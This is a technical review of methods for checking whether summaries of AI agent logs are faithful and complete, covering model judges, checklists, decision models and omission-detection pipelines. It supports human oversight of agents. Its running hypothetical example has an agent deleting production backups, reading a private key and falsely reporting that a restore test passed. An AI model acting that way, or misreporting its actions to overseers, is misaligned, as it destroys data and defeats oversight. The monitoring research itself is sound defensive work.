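The evidence is mixed on whether splitting a summary into facts helps. Peisakhovsky and colleagues had four large models from 2024 list the errors in 1,265 news summaries. The models' average F1 was 0.60 when they reasoned freely about the whole summary and 0.55 when they split it into facts first. Most of the difference came from Gemini 1.5 Pro, which fell from 0.57 to 0.42. For GPT-4o and Llama 3.1, the two methods scored nearly the same.

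Hobbs and Hinson tested GauntletScore, their company's product, which breaks a claim into parts and has two or three models from different providers judge each part. It caught 33 of 57 unsupported summaries of news articles, while one of its models reading each summary whole caught 21. According to the AI agents that reviewed the errors, the gain came largely from reading one sentence at a time, which isolated a single wrong detail. On claims from Wikipedia, however, GauntletScore accepted only 71% of the supported ones, against 88% for the same model alone, often because it rejected a claim over a fair paraphrase or a trivial detail. Summaries for overseers are usually several sentences long and mostly right, so they probably resemble the news summaries more.

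### Verdicts with reasons

The most common judge today is a general language model prompted to give a verdict and an explanation. *From Detection to Diagnosis* (2026) uses four output fields: pass or fail, a diagnosis, a list of the hallucinated passages and a corrected text. For the backup summary, a good judge would return "Fail", explain that the log records a failed restore test, quote "Restore test passed" and give the correct outcome. An overseer can check that diagnosis against the log in a minute, which they couldn't do with a bare score.

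Small models can also learn to explain their verdicts. In *FaithLens*, Si, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained an 8-billion-parameter model, rewarding it for both correct verdicts and good explanations. It outperformed GPT-5.2 and o3 on a set of 12 tasks. A company could run a model of that size on its own machines, so it would not have to send its logs to an outside provider.

Asking a model to list a summary's errors also seems to produce better verdicts than asking whether the whole summary is faithful. Peisakhovsky and colleagues compared the two methods, counting a summary as unfaithful if the model listed any errors. Every model had a higher F1 when asked for a list. When asked the yes-or-no question, the models raised fewer false alarms but missed many more unfaithful summaries.

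In 2026 several companies released *decision models*, which write no text and return only a choice from a fixed set of answers, with a probability for each. Liu, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection*, used five of these models and OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol to check 2,675 responses against their sources. The cheapest, Perplexity's Decider, cost 9 cents for the whole set, while GPT-6 Sol cost about $11. A company could afford to run Decider on every summary, but a reviewer would learn only that something in a summary was probably wrong.

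### What current judges score

The standard public test is LLM-AggreFact, which has 29,320 claims from 11 collections, each with a source text and a human label. It scores judges by balanced accuracy:

balanced accuracy = (share of supported claims kept + share of unsupported claims caught) / 2

Nimble v4 Max, a decision model, had the best published average in mid-November 2026, at 79.5%, and GauntletScore matched it. The next four systems scored between 78.5% and 79.0%. These differences mean little because the 95% interval around GauntletScore's result is about two points wide. One of GauntletScore's three models is a general-purpose frontier model, which alone scored 79.6% on a sample of 2,992 claims, compared with 80.0% for the whole system. The designs differ greatly in cost and in what they show a reviewer, but their average accuracy is nearly the same.

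The average also doesn't show how judges behave on summaries. Hobbs and Hinson give both rates for each collection. The last two columns show the results for one of GauntletScore's decision models when it reads each claim whole.

| Source text | Supported kept, GauntletScore | Unsupported caught, GauntletScore | Supported kept, one model | Unsupported caught, one model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News articles (CNN and Daily Mail) | 95% | 58% | 97% | 37% |
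| Broadcast interviews | 91% | 58% | 98% | 47% |
| Meetings | 88% | 73% | 97% | 65% |
| Average of all 11 collections | 82% | 77% | 89% | 67% |

On these three kinds of summary, false alarms are fairly rare, but the better system misses between a quarter and two-fifths of the unsupported summaries. Accuracy falls somewhat with source length, from 81% for sources under 200 words to 77% for those of 800 words or more. Agent logs are much longer, so the same judges would probably be less accurate on them.

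Some of the judges' apparent mistakes may be faults in the human labels, because a judge that correctly objects to a summary is marked wrong if people labelled it faithful. In *Averaging Bias*, Zhang, Feng and Zhou (2026) had five open models judge every sentence in four collections of summaries. In principle one unsupported sentence makes a summary unfaithful, but the human labels usually followed the average of the sentence verdicts more closely than the worst one. When a reviewer checked summaries that people had called faithful although all five models objected to some sentence, 61 of the 78 objections were upheld. Peisakhovsky and colleagues found errors in 128 of 500 summaries that earlier annotators had labelled consistent.

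Zhang and colleagues compared five models' verdicts with a person's on 492 sentences. The best model, Qwen3-32B, was wrong on 10% to 14% of sentences, depending on the collection, and the weakest, Llama 3.1 8B, on up to 29%. If errors are independent, a 10% error rate gives a 41% chance of at least one wrong verdict in a five-sentence summary, and a 29% rate gives an 82% chance. These are small models, and the largest current ones would probably do better.

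### Altered and invented content

Model judges detect some types of error much better than others. *DIAL-SUMMER* (Ramnath, Chitsazan and colleagues, 2026) provides the most detailed breakdown. The researchers had Llama 3.3 70B summarize 192 conversations between a person and an AI assistant, and had expert annotators mark ten types of error in the summaries. They then asked several models about each type separately. The table shows the models' balanced accuracy for whole summaries, where guessing would score 50%.

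| Error in the summary | GPT-5 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Events in the wrong order | 78% | 73% |
| Something a speaker claimed, stated as fact | 78% | 57% |
| Explanation added by the summarizer | 73% | 73% |
| Statement or action given to the wrong speaker | 71% | 73% |
| Real details wrongly linked | 69% | 54% |
| Statement that nobody made | 63% | 65% |
| Word or phrase changed so that the meaning changes | 55% | 52% |

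Both models did worst on changed meanings. This category includes swapped entities, such as tofu for mushrooms, and wrong numbers, such as a series called "Brooklyn 90" instead of 99. It would also include a test result changed from "failed" to "passed". Ramnath and colleagues suspect that the models were more lenient than the annotators, who were fairly harsh, so some of the missed changes may have been slight. Reversing a test result is a large change, so a judge would be more likely to notice it than the 55% suggests.

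The second row matters for agent logs, where a summarizer may report an agent's false claim that "All tests pass" as something that happened. A judge has to notice that the log contains the claim but no test run. GPT-5 was fairly good at the equivalent task in conversations, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 was little better than chance. Both models are more than a year old, and nobody seems to have repeated the test with current ones.

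Model judges catch unsupported details more easily when the details are false. Peisakhovsky and colleagues found that the errors the 2024 models missed were most often true details that were absent from the source. For instance, one article mentioned a Japanese spacecraft landing on an asteroid, and the summary correctly named the asteroid as Ryugu. When annotators replaced such details with similar but false ones, GPT-4o caught 88% of the replacements. It had apparently been using background knowledge as well as the article.

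A judge may therefore pass unsupported additions that sound right. Suppose the backup summary called prod.key "an RSA private key". The log shows only a file name, but a judge might accept the description because many such files are RSA private keys. An exact lookup would flag "RSA". The 2024 models also made the opposite mistake of flagging details that the summary had left out, even though they were told to check only what it contained.

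### How strict a judge is

Newer models can catch far more unsupported content, but they can also wrongly flag more sound responses. In the test by Liu and colleagues, GPT-6 Sol missed 5.9% of the responses that conflicted with their source or went beyond it, and wrongly flagged 28.8% of the sound ones. Perplexity's Decider missed 31.5% and wrongly flagged 3.2%. Both had a balanced accuracy of 82.7%.

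Suppose that 50 of 1,000 summaries are unfaithful. At these rates, GPT-6 Sol would catch 47 of them but also flag 274 sound summaries, so a reviewer would have to open 321 logs. Decider would catch 34 and flag 30 sound ones, leaving 64 logs to open. The better choice depends on how much reviewing time the company has and how much harm could come from the 13 additional unfaithful summaries that Decider would miss compared with GPT-6 Sol.

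The judge's stated confidence does little to separate correct flags from incorrect ones. Across five kinds of error, GPT-6 Sol was at least 90% confident in 88% of its decisions and in 69% of its mistakes. Decision models were mostly less overconfident. Liu and colleagues used these models' confidence to build a cascade, in which the most accurate model makes the decisions but passes its least confident cases to another. On responses checked against a source, the cascade raised balanced accuracy to 84.6%, at a few per cent of GPT-6 Sol's cost.

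#### Checklists

Many companies give the judge a checklist of yes-or-no questions and fail the text if any answer is no. Asgari, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Rubrics Carry the Standard*, measured how this affects the judge's strictness. Their judge, Claude Sonnet 5.5, assessed 146 summaries of conversations and 160 responses based on news articles or retrieved passages, first giving a free verdict and then using checklists of increasing length.

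| Instructions | Conversation summaries: sound passed | Flawed caught | Responses from sources: sound passed | Flawed caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free verdict | 91% | 76% | 81% | 88% |
| 3 checks | 86% | 77% | 78% | 93% |
| 6 checks | 80% | 81% | 56% | 96% |
| 10 checks | 77% | 84% | 41% | 95% |

Small error rates add up across checks, as they do across flagged entities. If ten checks each wrongly fail 5% of sound summaries and their errors are independent, only about 60% of sound summaries will pass all ten. Some checks are also too strict. One of the ten forbade inferences and generalizations beyond what the source directly supports, and it alone failed more than half of the sound answers to questions. Such a check could fail a summary of the backup log for giving the correct total of 201.

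Asking a model to improve the checklist made it worse. Asgari and colleagues started with a version that had been adjusted using human labels and passed 78.4% of the consistent conversation summaries. Claude Opus 5.5 then reviewed the checks for gaps and ambiguities, and tightened clauses that had been relaxed to fit the labels. After one round, the checklist passed only 54.9% of the consistent summaries. After a second, it passed 58.8%, and the share of flawed summaries it caught had risen only from 81.6% to 85.7% over the two rounds.

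Human labels worked much better. When the researchers showed Opus 48 labelled responses, the share of sound responses that its checklist passed rose from 43% to 71%, and the checklist caught almost as many flawed ones as before. They also tested ways to keep useful checks from being lost during revision. Letting the model only delete or merge checks did less damage than letting it revise them freely. Another method froze the checks that came from people or labels. It also rejected any edit that made the checklist miss a flawed example only one check had caught, or fail a sound example. This method preserved the pass rate for responses and recovered about half of the loss on conversation summaries.

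A more lenient scoring rule also helps. On security reports, allowing one "no" raised the share of sound reports that passed from 6% to 69%. But overseers should be wary of this rule, because it could also pass a summary with one false line, such as the one about the restore test.

Companies that test a judge mainly on planted errors may not notice that it is too strict. One checklist passed under 6% of sound security reports and caught almost every flawed one. On a test set in which 90% of the reports are flawed, its accuracy is 89%. Reporting the share of sound reports passed separately from the share of flawed reports caught exposes the problem.

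#### The judges and verifiers of SLS-BENCH

*SLS-BENCH* deals with strictness by pairing two judges. To calibrate them, Iakovlev and colleagues took ten incidents and had a model write five versions of each reference summary, one for each quality level. The best was a close paraphrase, the next three were progressively more damaged, and the worst described a different incident. Each judge had to identify the level of all 50 summaries. GPT-5.2 was right 90% of the time and Claude Sonnet 4.6 was right 62% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing.

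GPT-5.2 was nevertheless slightly too strict, penalizing harmless extra details even after the researchers rewrote its instructions. Sonnet was more lenient about these details but missed more real faults. The benchmark averages the two judges' scores. This works for ranking models, since the judges put the 14 models in almost the same order (rank correlation 0.98), but it works less well for deciding about a single summary. If only one judge finds a serious fault, the average is a middling score, when the overseer would rather see the objection.

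The benchmark also uses GPT-5.2 as a *verifier* to check its own components, for example whether a reference summary agrees with the structured description of the incident. Iakovlev and colleagues planted violations in 50 accepted items of each kind, and the verifiers caught 98%. Items had to pass several times in a row because many that passed once later failed for genuine faults. After ten passes, most remaining failures came from overly rigid readings of the rules. The 98% shows how well a strong model can apply precise criteria to a compact source. It does not measure false alarms, and the verifiers never had to compare an agent's summary with a long log.

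### When judge and summarizer come from the same family

Companies often use one family of models for several tasks. Anthropic's monitoring, for example, uses Claude models both to scan transcripts and to summarize them. A judge from the same family as the summarizer is convenient, but it may be biased towards that model's summaries.

Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Judges Matters*, measured how much judges from four families of open models favour their own family's answers. Each judge compared pairs of chat answers from all the families. To separate bias from quality, the researchers compared different judges' verdicts on the same answers. Gemma's answers, for example, received 54% of the available support from the Gemma judge and 46% from the others. Every family favoured its own, by 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points. Familiar wording seems to explain part of this bias, because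 text from a judge's own family was about twice as predictable to it, and adjusting for predictability reduced the effect by 61%.

These were older models choosing the better of two answers, not checking one against a source. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) comes closer, since its judges apply fixed criteria. Most of them gave too much credit to models from their own family. The ratios measuring this favouritism ranged from 0.72 to 1.41 for the Gemma, Llama and Qwen judges, where 1 means none. GPT-5's ratio reached 11.91 on coding tasks. In *Blind to the Human Touch* (2026), almost all judges preferred summaries written by language models to those written by people, and the preference grew as the wording of the two diverged.

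Some of a model's preference for its own summaries may be deserved, so *Breaking the Mirror* (2025) counts a model's choice of its own summary as illegitimate only if judges from other model families prefer the alternative.

When a judge checks a single summary, favouritism would show up as missed errors. In *DIAL-SUMMER*, a Llama model wrote the summaries and another Llama model was among the judges. Ramnath and colleagues warn that this judge's results may be biased. It detected hallucinations in individual sentences about as well as GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 (63% balanced accuracy, against 61% and 62%), but it did worse on whole summaries (61%, against 67% and 68%). It was also an older model than either, so the comparison doesn't show whether it favoured the Llama summaries.

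Shared knowledge may be a bigger risk than favouritism. Judges tend to miss added details that match their own knowledge, and two models from the same family probably have much the same knowledge. A judge would then be likely to miss details that a summarizer from its own family added from that knowledge. This is an inference rather than a measured result, but it applies even if the judge doesn't favour models from its own family.

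The obvious remedy is a judge from another model family, or a panel of judges. In the study by Awuni and colleagues, the make-up of the panel changed 18.5% of outcomes compared with a panel that gave every family equal weight. GauntletScore uses models from three providers and counts evidence against a claim only if two of its models agree. Compared with its strictest model alone, it kept 2.7 percentage points more of the supported claims and caught 2.0 points fewer of the unsupported ones. That trade-off makes sense for routine summaries, but for a summary that reports on production systems, a single flag from an unrelated model may be enough reason to open the log.

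#### Order, format and repeated runs

Judges that compare two texts are also sensitive to their order. Awuni and colleagues showed judges each pair in both orders, and the verdict reversed in 55.4% of cases. A judge choosing at random would reverse only half the time, so the order was influencing the choice. Overall, the judges picked the first answer 78% of the time.

The order in which a judge sees summaries matters only if an overseer's pipeline generates several drafts and has the judge choose the best. *Blind to the Human Touch* found the order effect stronger when the summaries were similar, as two drafts from one model usually are. Judging each pair in both orders, and counting it as a tie if the choice changes, removes the effect but also discards any real preference in those pairs. Judging each draft separately against the log avoids the problem.

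The format of the question can matter as much as the choice of judge. Asgari and colleagues had three Claude models rate sound security reports from 1 to 5 and passed only those rated 5. Haiku passed 12.5% of them, Sonnet 56% and Opus 79%. A threshold set for one model may therefore be useless for a closely related one, so a company should recalibrate it with every upgrade. With yes-or-no checks, the three models agreed on 97% to 98% of answers. But for responses based on sources, combining the ten checks into one paragraph and asking for an overall verdict raised the share of sound responses that passed from 41% to 75%.

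That close agreement makes yes-or-no checks a good format, but it gives little reason to use another Claude model for a second opinion. The study included no judges from other families, so it can't show whether the three agreed because the questions were clear or because they make the same mistakes.

Verdicts also vary a little between runs. When Asgari and colleagues repeated a checklist with the same judge, up to 3.2% of the answers changed. Ramnath and colleagues reduced this variation by running each judge five times and combining the answers.

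Running a model judge several times doesn't correct an error it makes every time. In *From Tokens to Semantics*, Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues (2026) sampled several answers to each question to see whether disagreement would reveal hallucinations. On a set of financial summaries, the samples all had the same meaning in 99% of the hallucinated cases. Five matching verdicts from a judge are likewise no better evidence than one if the judge shares the summarizer's mistaken assumption.

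## Why model judges miss what is absent, and what helps

A model judge can find false statements in a summary by checking each line against the log, but this check can miss omissions. The backup summary never mentions /home/deploy/prod.key, so a judge could check every line of it without ever considering the key. To find the omission, the judge has to start from the log and look for what the summary leaves out. Language models have been poor at this, even when given the complete original.

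### AbsenceBench

*AbsenceBench* (Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2025) gave 14 models a document and a copy with about a tenth of its lines removed, and asked them to list the missing lines. The documents were poems, number sequences and proposed code changes. The two versions together averaged only 5,000 tokens. Gemini 2.5 Flash had the highest average F1, at 71%, followed by Claude 3.7 Sonnet at 70%. Both scored above 95% on the number sequences, but no model exceeded 40% on the code changes, which resemble agent logs more than the poems or number sequences do.

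Three of the models also looked for lines that the researchers had added. They scored about 99.5% on the poems and at least 86% on the code. This comparison probably exaggerates the difference, because the added lines came from Harry Potter and would stand out in almost any poem or program.

Language models use a mechanism called *attention*, which links each token they write to relevant tokens elsewhere in the text. Fu and colleagues suggest that models can't easily detect a gap through attention, because a deleted line leaves no tokens in the copy to link to. To test this, they put a marker reading "missing line" wherever they had removed text. Claude's average rose from 67% to 83%, GPT-4.1-mini's from 36% to 52% and Llama 4 Maverick's from 40% to 62%. The result fits the explanation but doesn't prove it, since the marker also reveals where each gap is, which would help any reader.

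Models did worse when fewer lines were missing, which is a problem for an overseer worried about a single dropped line. Letting Claude and Gemini reason before answering improved their scores by only 7.9% and added an average of 8,000 tokens, more than the length of the two documents.

A simple program that compares the two versions line by line would solve the whole task without a model. The scores are also out of date, because the models tested are from early 2025 and current ones would probably do much better. Even a perfect score wouldn't show that a model can find omissions in a summary. A summary rewords and condenses its source, so neither a model nor a program can just match the lines.

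### Clinical notes with one known omission

Fox and colleagues tested this harder task in 2026, in the same paper that supplied the severity rubric. They needed clinical notes that lacked exactly one known fact. Notes written by clinicians could not serve as the complete versions, because a model that compared 98 published notes from two collections with the consultation transcripts found at least one material discrepancy in every note. The average was 7 per note in one collection and 11 in the other.

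They therefore built the answer key from the transcripts. A model listed the facts in each consultation without seeing any note, and three further model calls checked the list. The researchers then had a model repair the clinician's note until it agreed with the list. To test the extraction step, they ran it on consultations whose facts people had already written down, and it recovered 646 of 650.

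Removing a fact completely was hard because about a third of the facts appeared in more than one place. A symptom might appear in the patient's history and again in the reasoning behind the diagnosis. When the researchers tried to delete every mention of a fact, a panel of models from two families rejected 55 of 126 attempts, mostly because a trace of the fact remained or the note no longer read naturally.

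The finished benchmark has 500 pairs, each with a note containing one error and its "clean twin", the same note without the error. The main evaluation used 495 pairs, 293 with an omission and 202 with an added or altered statement. In 150 of the omission pairs, the note kept no trace of the missing fact, while in the rest some trace remained.

#### The scores of ordinary judges

Fox and colleagues built eight judges by combining three choices. A judge checked either faithfulness alone or completeness as well, it answered yes or no or gave a score from 0 to 10, and it ran either once or eight times. All eight used the same GPT-family model. The researchers measured how well each judge could tell a flawed note from its clean twin:

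paired discrimination = share of pairs in which the flawed note scores lower + half the share of ties

The best of the eight judges gave the note with the omission a lower score in 43% of pairs and the same score in 41%, so its paired discrimination was about 0.63, compared with 0.5 for guessing.

Across the eight designs, paired discrimination ranged from 0.79 to 0.94 for added or altered content, but only from 0.50 to 0.63 for omissions. The table shows four of the designs and a later test of one of them on Gemini 3.1 Pro. Its last two columns give the results when a judge received one note at a time, as it would in practice.

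| Judge | Paired, added or altered | Paired, omitted | Notes with omissions flagged | Clean notes flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT, faithfulness only, yes or no, one run | 0.88 | 0.50 | 9.6% | 8.9% |
| GPT, completeness too, yes or no, one run | 0.79 | 0.54 | 40.3% | 31.8% |
| GPT, completeness too, score, one run | 0.90 | 0.59 | 4.7% | 5.7% |
| GPT, completeness too, score, eight runs | 0.94 | 0.63 | 8.3% | 6.5% |
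| Gemini, completeness too, score, one run | 0.96 | 0.68 | 19.9% | 2.1% |

None of the GPT judges was usable on single notes. Most of them flagged notes with omissions hardly more often than clean notes, and those that flagged at least 40% of the omissions also flagged about a third of the clean notes.

The Gemini judge also did much worse on omissions than on other errors, but it caught one omission in five with few false alarms. It may have done better than the GPT judges partly because Gemini always reasons to some extent, whereas they had to answer without reasoning and within 1,024 tokens. Fox and colleagues chose those settings to match the budgets of deployed systems. The near-chance results therefore apply to fast, low-budget judges and may not hold for model judges in general. The gap between omissions and other errors is better established, since it appeared with both models.

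People may not have the same gap between catching omissions and catching factual errors. In an experiment that Fox and colleagues cite, physicians reviewing AI-drafted messages to patients caught only between a quarter and a third of the planted omissions, and about the same share of the planted factual errors. Their task was different from the model judges' task, so the comparison is only suggestive.

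### Rewording, voting and prompt optimization

The obvious remedies mostly changed how many notes the judge flagged without making its flags more accurate. Telling the yes-or-no judge to also check completeness made it flag four times as many notes with omissions, but also more than three times as many clean ones. Switching from yes-or-no answers to scores made it flag fewer of both. Running the judge eight times and combining the answers raised paired discrimination on omissions by an average of only 0.036.

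One change of wording did help. Fox and colleagues compared three versions of a judge from their own company's evaluation system. Under the judge's original instructions, omissions did not count as errors.

| Instruction about omissions | Notes with omissions flagged | Clean notes flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Omissions are not errors | 16.4% | 12.1% |
| No instruction | 13.1% | 12.1% |
| Report clinically significant omissions | 25.6% | 12.1% |

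Telling a judge explicitly to report omissions is worthwhile, but even with that instruction, the judge missed three-quarters of them and flagged one in eight clean notes.

The researchers also tried GEPA, a program that improves prompts automatically. It runs a prompt on examples, has a model study the mistakes and rewrite the prompt, and keeps the rewrite if it scores better. In the main test, the best rewrite for a judge of whole notes improved paired discrimination by only 0.004 on consultations not used in the search. A rewrite for a judge of single facts raised the score by 0.052 on the 20 consultations used to select that rewrite, but lowered it by 0.023 on the new ones. A company that optimizes a judge's prompt should therefore set aside some examples for a final test.

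The settings may have contributed more to this failure than the method did. GEPA had to test every candidate prompt without reasoning and within 1,024 tokens. In an earlier search, GEPA's winning prompt told the judge to list the facts in the transcript and then check the note for each one, which takes far more than 1,024 tokens. When Fox and colleagues later let the judge reason at length with the same prompt, its paired discrimination on omissions rose from 0.55 to 0.67. Nobody has repeated the search with the larger budget.

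### Listing the facts first

"Is anything missing from this note?" gives a judge nothing specific to look for, whereas "Does this note record the patient's clindamycin allergy?" does. Fox and colleagues built a pipeline that turns the general question into many specific ones:

1. A model lists the important facts in the transcript without seeing the note, about 39 per consultation.
2. Another model removes unsupported and duplicate facts and grades the rest as critical, supporting or peripheral.
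3. The judge checks the note for each fact and marks it as fully present, partly present or absent. Another model takes a second look at the absent ones.
4. A fixed rule flags the note if any critical fact is absent.

The pipeline flagged 72 of the 293 notes with omissions (24.6%) and 3 of the 112 clean notes (2.7%). It caught 40% of the critical omissions.

Much of this success comes from the rule in the last step. A more common approach is to average the verdicts into a coverage score, but one missing fact among 38 hardly changes an average. Key-entity recall has the same weakness. Coverage averaged 95.3% for clean notes and 92.9% for notes with an omission. On a subset of 131 omissions, the rule caught 20.6%, while a threshold on the coverage score caught 7.6% at the same false-alarm rate.

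The prompt that GEPA evolved follows a similar procedure in a single call. The judge lists and checks the facts as it reasons, then returns a score out of 10. Fox and colleagues ran it three times on each note and flagged the note if at least two scores were below 10. This caught 36.9% of the omissions, and 59% of the critical ones, but also flagged 6.2% of clean notes. The prompt costs about a tenth as much per note as the pipeline, but its flag is only a number, so a reviewer has to compare the whole note with the transcript. The pipeline names the missing fact and quotes the passage that supports it, which a reviewer can check in seconds.

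To find out which part of the pipeline helped most, the researchers tested several combinations on the same 131 omissions.

| What the judge had | Paired discrimination on omissions |
|---|---|
| A general question, one score | 0.57 |
| A general question and the list of facts, one score | 0.63 |
| A general question and time to reason, one score | 0.67 |
| A general question, the list and time to reason, one score | 0.70 |
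| A separate question about each fact | 0.79 |

The list alone accounts for roughly a third of the improvement from 0.57 to 0.79, and the separate questions account for the rest. Reasoning also helps, but even with the list it doesn't make up for the lack of separate questions. The shares are approximate because some figures come from a single run.

Checking whether a summary includes the transcript's facts does little to catch invented content, because a summary can include every real fact and still add false ones. On added or altered statements, the pipeline's coverage score had a paired discrimination of only 0.66, compared with up to 0.94 for the ordinary judges. A company that uses such a pipeline still needs a faithfulness check. The evolved prompt doesn't have this drawback and scored 0.98.

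### How many flags are right

The value of a flag depends on how common omissions are. Suppose 100 of 1,000 notes have an omission and the benchmark's detection rates hold.

| Method | True flags | False flags | Share of flags that are right | Omissions missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best ordinary GPT judge | 8 | 59 | 12% | 92 |
| Ordinary Gemini judge | 20 | 19 | 51% | 80 |
| Pipeline | 25 | 24 | 50% | 75 |
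| Evolved prompt | 37 | 56 | 40% | 63 |

A reviewer who follows up the pipeline's flags would find a real omission about half the time, which is reasonable when each flag names what to look for. But an unflagged note is hardly safer than an unchecked one. Of the 951 notes that the pipeline doesn't flag, 75 (7.9%) have an omission, compared with 10% of notes before the check. With the evolved prompt, 7.0% of unflagged notes have an omission.

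If omissions are rarer, a larger share of the flags will be false. With only 10 omissions in 1,000 notes, the pipeline would raise two or three true flags and about 27 false ones. The number of false flags is also uncertain, because the 2.7% rate is based on three clean notes. Its 95% interval runs from 0.9% to 7.6%, so 900 clean notes could produce between 8 and 68 false flags.

A better judge reduces the pipeline's lead. With Gemini checking the facts, the pipeline caught 22.1% of the omissions in the subset, compared with 16.5% for the ordinary Gemini judge, both with a false-alarm rate of 2.1%. For a company with a strong judge, the main reason to use the pipeline may be that it names the missing fact.

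#### Real notes

All these rates come from notes with a single planted error. Fox and colleagues also ran both methods on 261 notes from their census of commercial scribes, 87 of which had a verified omission. The pipeline flagged 52% of those 87 notes and 22% of the others. The evolved prompt flagged 85% of the 87 and 44% of the others. Some of the apparent false alarms may have been correct, because real notes leave out more facts than the repaired ones and the census didn't verify every omission.

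After the researchers chose a stricter threshold for these notes, the evolved prompt caught 32% of the omissions with a false-alarm rate of 5%. A company would therefore have to set the threshold on its own summaries, including some that people had confirmed to be complete. The pipeline's flags remained informative on real notes. Of the 45 notes it correctly flagged, 34 had a flag naming the fact the census had verified, according to an automatic comparison of the wording.

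### Facts that survive elsewhere in the note

In 57 of the omission pairs, the main statement of a fact is gone but the fact still appears elsewhere in the note. The pipeline flagged none of these notes. The evolved prompt flagged four, or 7%, about the same rate as for clean notes. Giving the judge more time to reason didn't help either.

It is debatable whether this is a failure. If the judge is asked whether a note contains a fact and the fact is there, "yes" is the right answer. But the surviving statement was nearly always under a different heading, so someone who reads only one section would miss it. For example, a longer summary of the backup run might omit prd-backups-eu from its list of deletions but mention, in a paragraph about storage costs, that the agent removed 14 objects from that bucket. A judge would correctly find the fact in the summary, but an overseer who relied on the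 list would not know that the agent had deleted production backups.

Fox and colleagues propose checking each section separately but haven't tested the idea. It would be easy to apply to summaries with fixed fields, because a judge could check whether the deletions field itself mentions the bucket.

### The researchers' commercial interest

Fox and colleagues, who designed the pipeline, work at Composo, a company that sells evaluation tools. The paper's lead author, a physician, checked samples of the results. In ten cases where the pipeline and the best ordinary judge disagreed, the physician sided with the pipeline every time, without knowing which system gave which verdict. The researchers published the benchmark, the prompts and the judges' verdicts on it, so others can check most of the work.

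The pipeline may also have an advantage because, like the procedure that created the benchmark, it begins by listing facts from the transcript. The researchers address this with a cruder method that also lists facts but uses entirely different prompts. It distinguished the same pairs just as well (0.80 against 0.79), so the advantage doesn't seem to depend on the pipeline's prompts. However, no outside clinician has confirmed that the facts the researchers removed belonged in the notes.

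### Other studies of missing content

*Same Verdict, Different Reasons* (2026) supports the finding that ordinary judges are poor at detecting omissions. Three models judged whether a medical chatbot's answers to patients were complete, and the researchers compared the verdicts with clinicians' labels. The chance that a judge would rate a randomly chosen incomplete answer as worse than a complete one ranged from 0.49 to 0.66, where guessing would give 0.5. To catch 90% of the incomplete answers, clinicians would still have had to review more than 90% of all answers. Worked examples and more detailed rubrics changed how strict the judges were but didn't make them better at telling complete answers from incomplete ones.

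Even when a model and a clinician agreed that an answer was incomplete, they named the same main omission only 24.6% of the time, and in 30.2% of cases their concerns were entirely different. A judge can therefore correctly flag an answer as incomplete but point the reviewer to the wrong omission. This is another reason to prefer a check that names the missing fact and quotes the source.

The detailed rubrics in that study may have failed where Fox and colleagues' lists succeeded because a rubric describes the qualities of a good answer, while a list contains particular facts from a source. A model couldn't make such a list for a chatbot's answer, because there is no transcript or log to take the facts from.

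#### The mental-health chatbot study

Hussain, Malin and colleagues (2026), in *Blending Human and LLM Expertise to Detect Hallucinations and Omissions*, tested judges on a chatbot's replies to people asking about mental health. In one omission, a user mentions thoughts of self-harm, and the chatbot suggests talking to a friend but gives no crisis line. According to the paper's text, OpenAI's o3 found every omission, but only 18.6% of its flags were right. The paper's results table instead lists 85.6% of omissions found and 20.2% of flags right.

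Either way, the judge was hardly better than one that flags every reply. The accuracy in the table implies that about 18% of the replies had omissions, so a judge that flagged every reply would have found all the omissions, and about 18% of its flags would have been correct. A judge that finds every omission is useful only if it also leaves most sound replies unflagged.

Hussain and colleagues had more success with classifiers trained on features such as a reply's relevance and professional tone. The best one caught 63% of the omissions, and 66% of its flags were correct. But half of the replies in that test had omissions, which makes a high share of correct flags much easier to reach than when omissions are rare.

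#### A better list of facts

*OmitEHR*, the system that learns from doctors' own summaries, also lists what matters before checking whether it is present. In the blind test by Lin and colleagues, both doctors confirmed 28% of its candidate omissions but only 7% of those from a version that relied on GPT-5-mini. Both versions used the same model to check for presence, so the difference came from how they ranked the sentences. Separate questions help a judge, but the usefulness of the answers depends on how well the list captures what matters.

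Lin and colleagues measured how many of the system's flags were right, but not how many omissions it missed. The 100 sentences it checks included about half of the sentences reflected in the doctors' own summaries. The doctors also saw no decoys, so the test doesn't show how readily they would have confirmed a flag that was wrong.

### From clinical notes to agent logs

None of these experiments used agent logs, which would be harder in some ways. A good consultation note contains nearly all of the roughly 40 important facts, while a good summary of a long log leaves out almost all of its thousands of events. When Fox and colleagues changed their rule to flag missing supporting facts as well as critical ones, it caught 59% of the omissions but flagged 36% of the clean notes. With agent logs, such a rule would flag nearly every summary, so the list has to be short and limited to critical facts.

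A model also can't read 13 million tokens in one pass, so it would have to extract facts from one part of the log at a time. It could then miss a fact that matters only in combination with another, such as a limit the user set hours before the agent broke it.

Logs are easier in one respect, because a program can take many of the critical facts directly from the recorded tool calls, just as it does when a policy fixes the list of key entities. Each fact then becomes a specific question for the judge. For the backup log, the questions would include "Does the summary say that the agent deleted 14 objects from prd-backups-eu?", "Does it say that the agent read /home/deploy/prod.key?" and "Does it say that the restore test failed?", and the answer to all three is no.

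## Rules and model judges compared and combined

Suppose a summary of the backup log read: "The agent deleted 14 objects from stg-backups-eu and 187 from prd-backups-eu." Both numbers and both buckets are in the log, so the sentence has a source precision of 1.0. It would also pass a search for the name of the production bucket. But it swaps the two counts, so an overseer would think the agent had destroyed about 13 times as many production backups as it did. A name lookup can't detect this error or the false claim "Restore test passed", which contains no names to look up.

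A model judge can in principle catch both errors, but it may miss a wrong bucket name that a program would find in a fraction of a second.

### Errors that each check catches

| In the summary | Rules | Model judge | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented identifier (stg-backups-us) | Catch it, if they require the whole name | Often catches it, unless the name sounds right | Rules: how they work. Judge: measured on news |
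| Wrong number (41 objects for 14) | Catch it, unless the log has a 41 in the same field | Uncertain | Rules: how they work. Judge: conflicting measurements on other kinds of text |
| Dropped identifier (prod.key) | Catch it, if it is on the list | Mostly misses it, unless asked about that file | Rules: how they work. Judge: measured on clinical notes |
| Paraphrased name ("the production bucket"), not an error | Raise a false alarm, unless they have a list of aliases | Usually accepts it | Rules: measured on news. Judge: mostly how it works |
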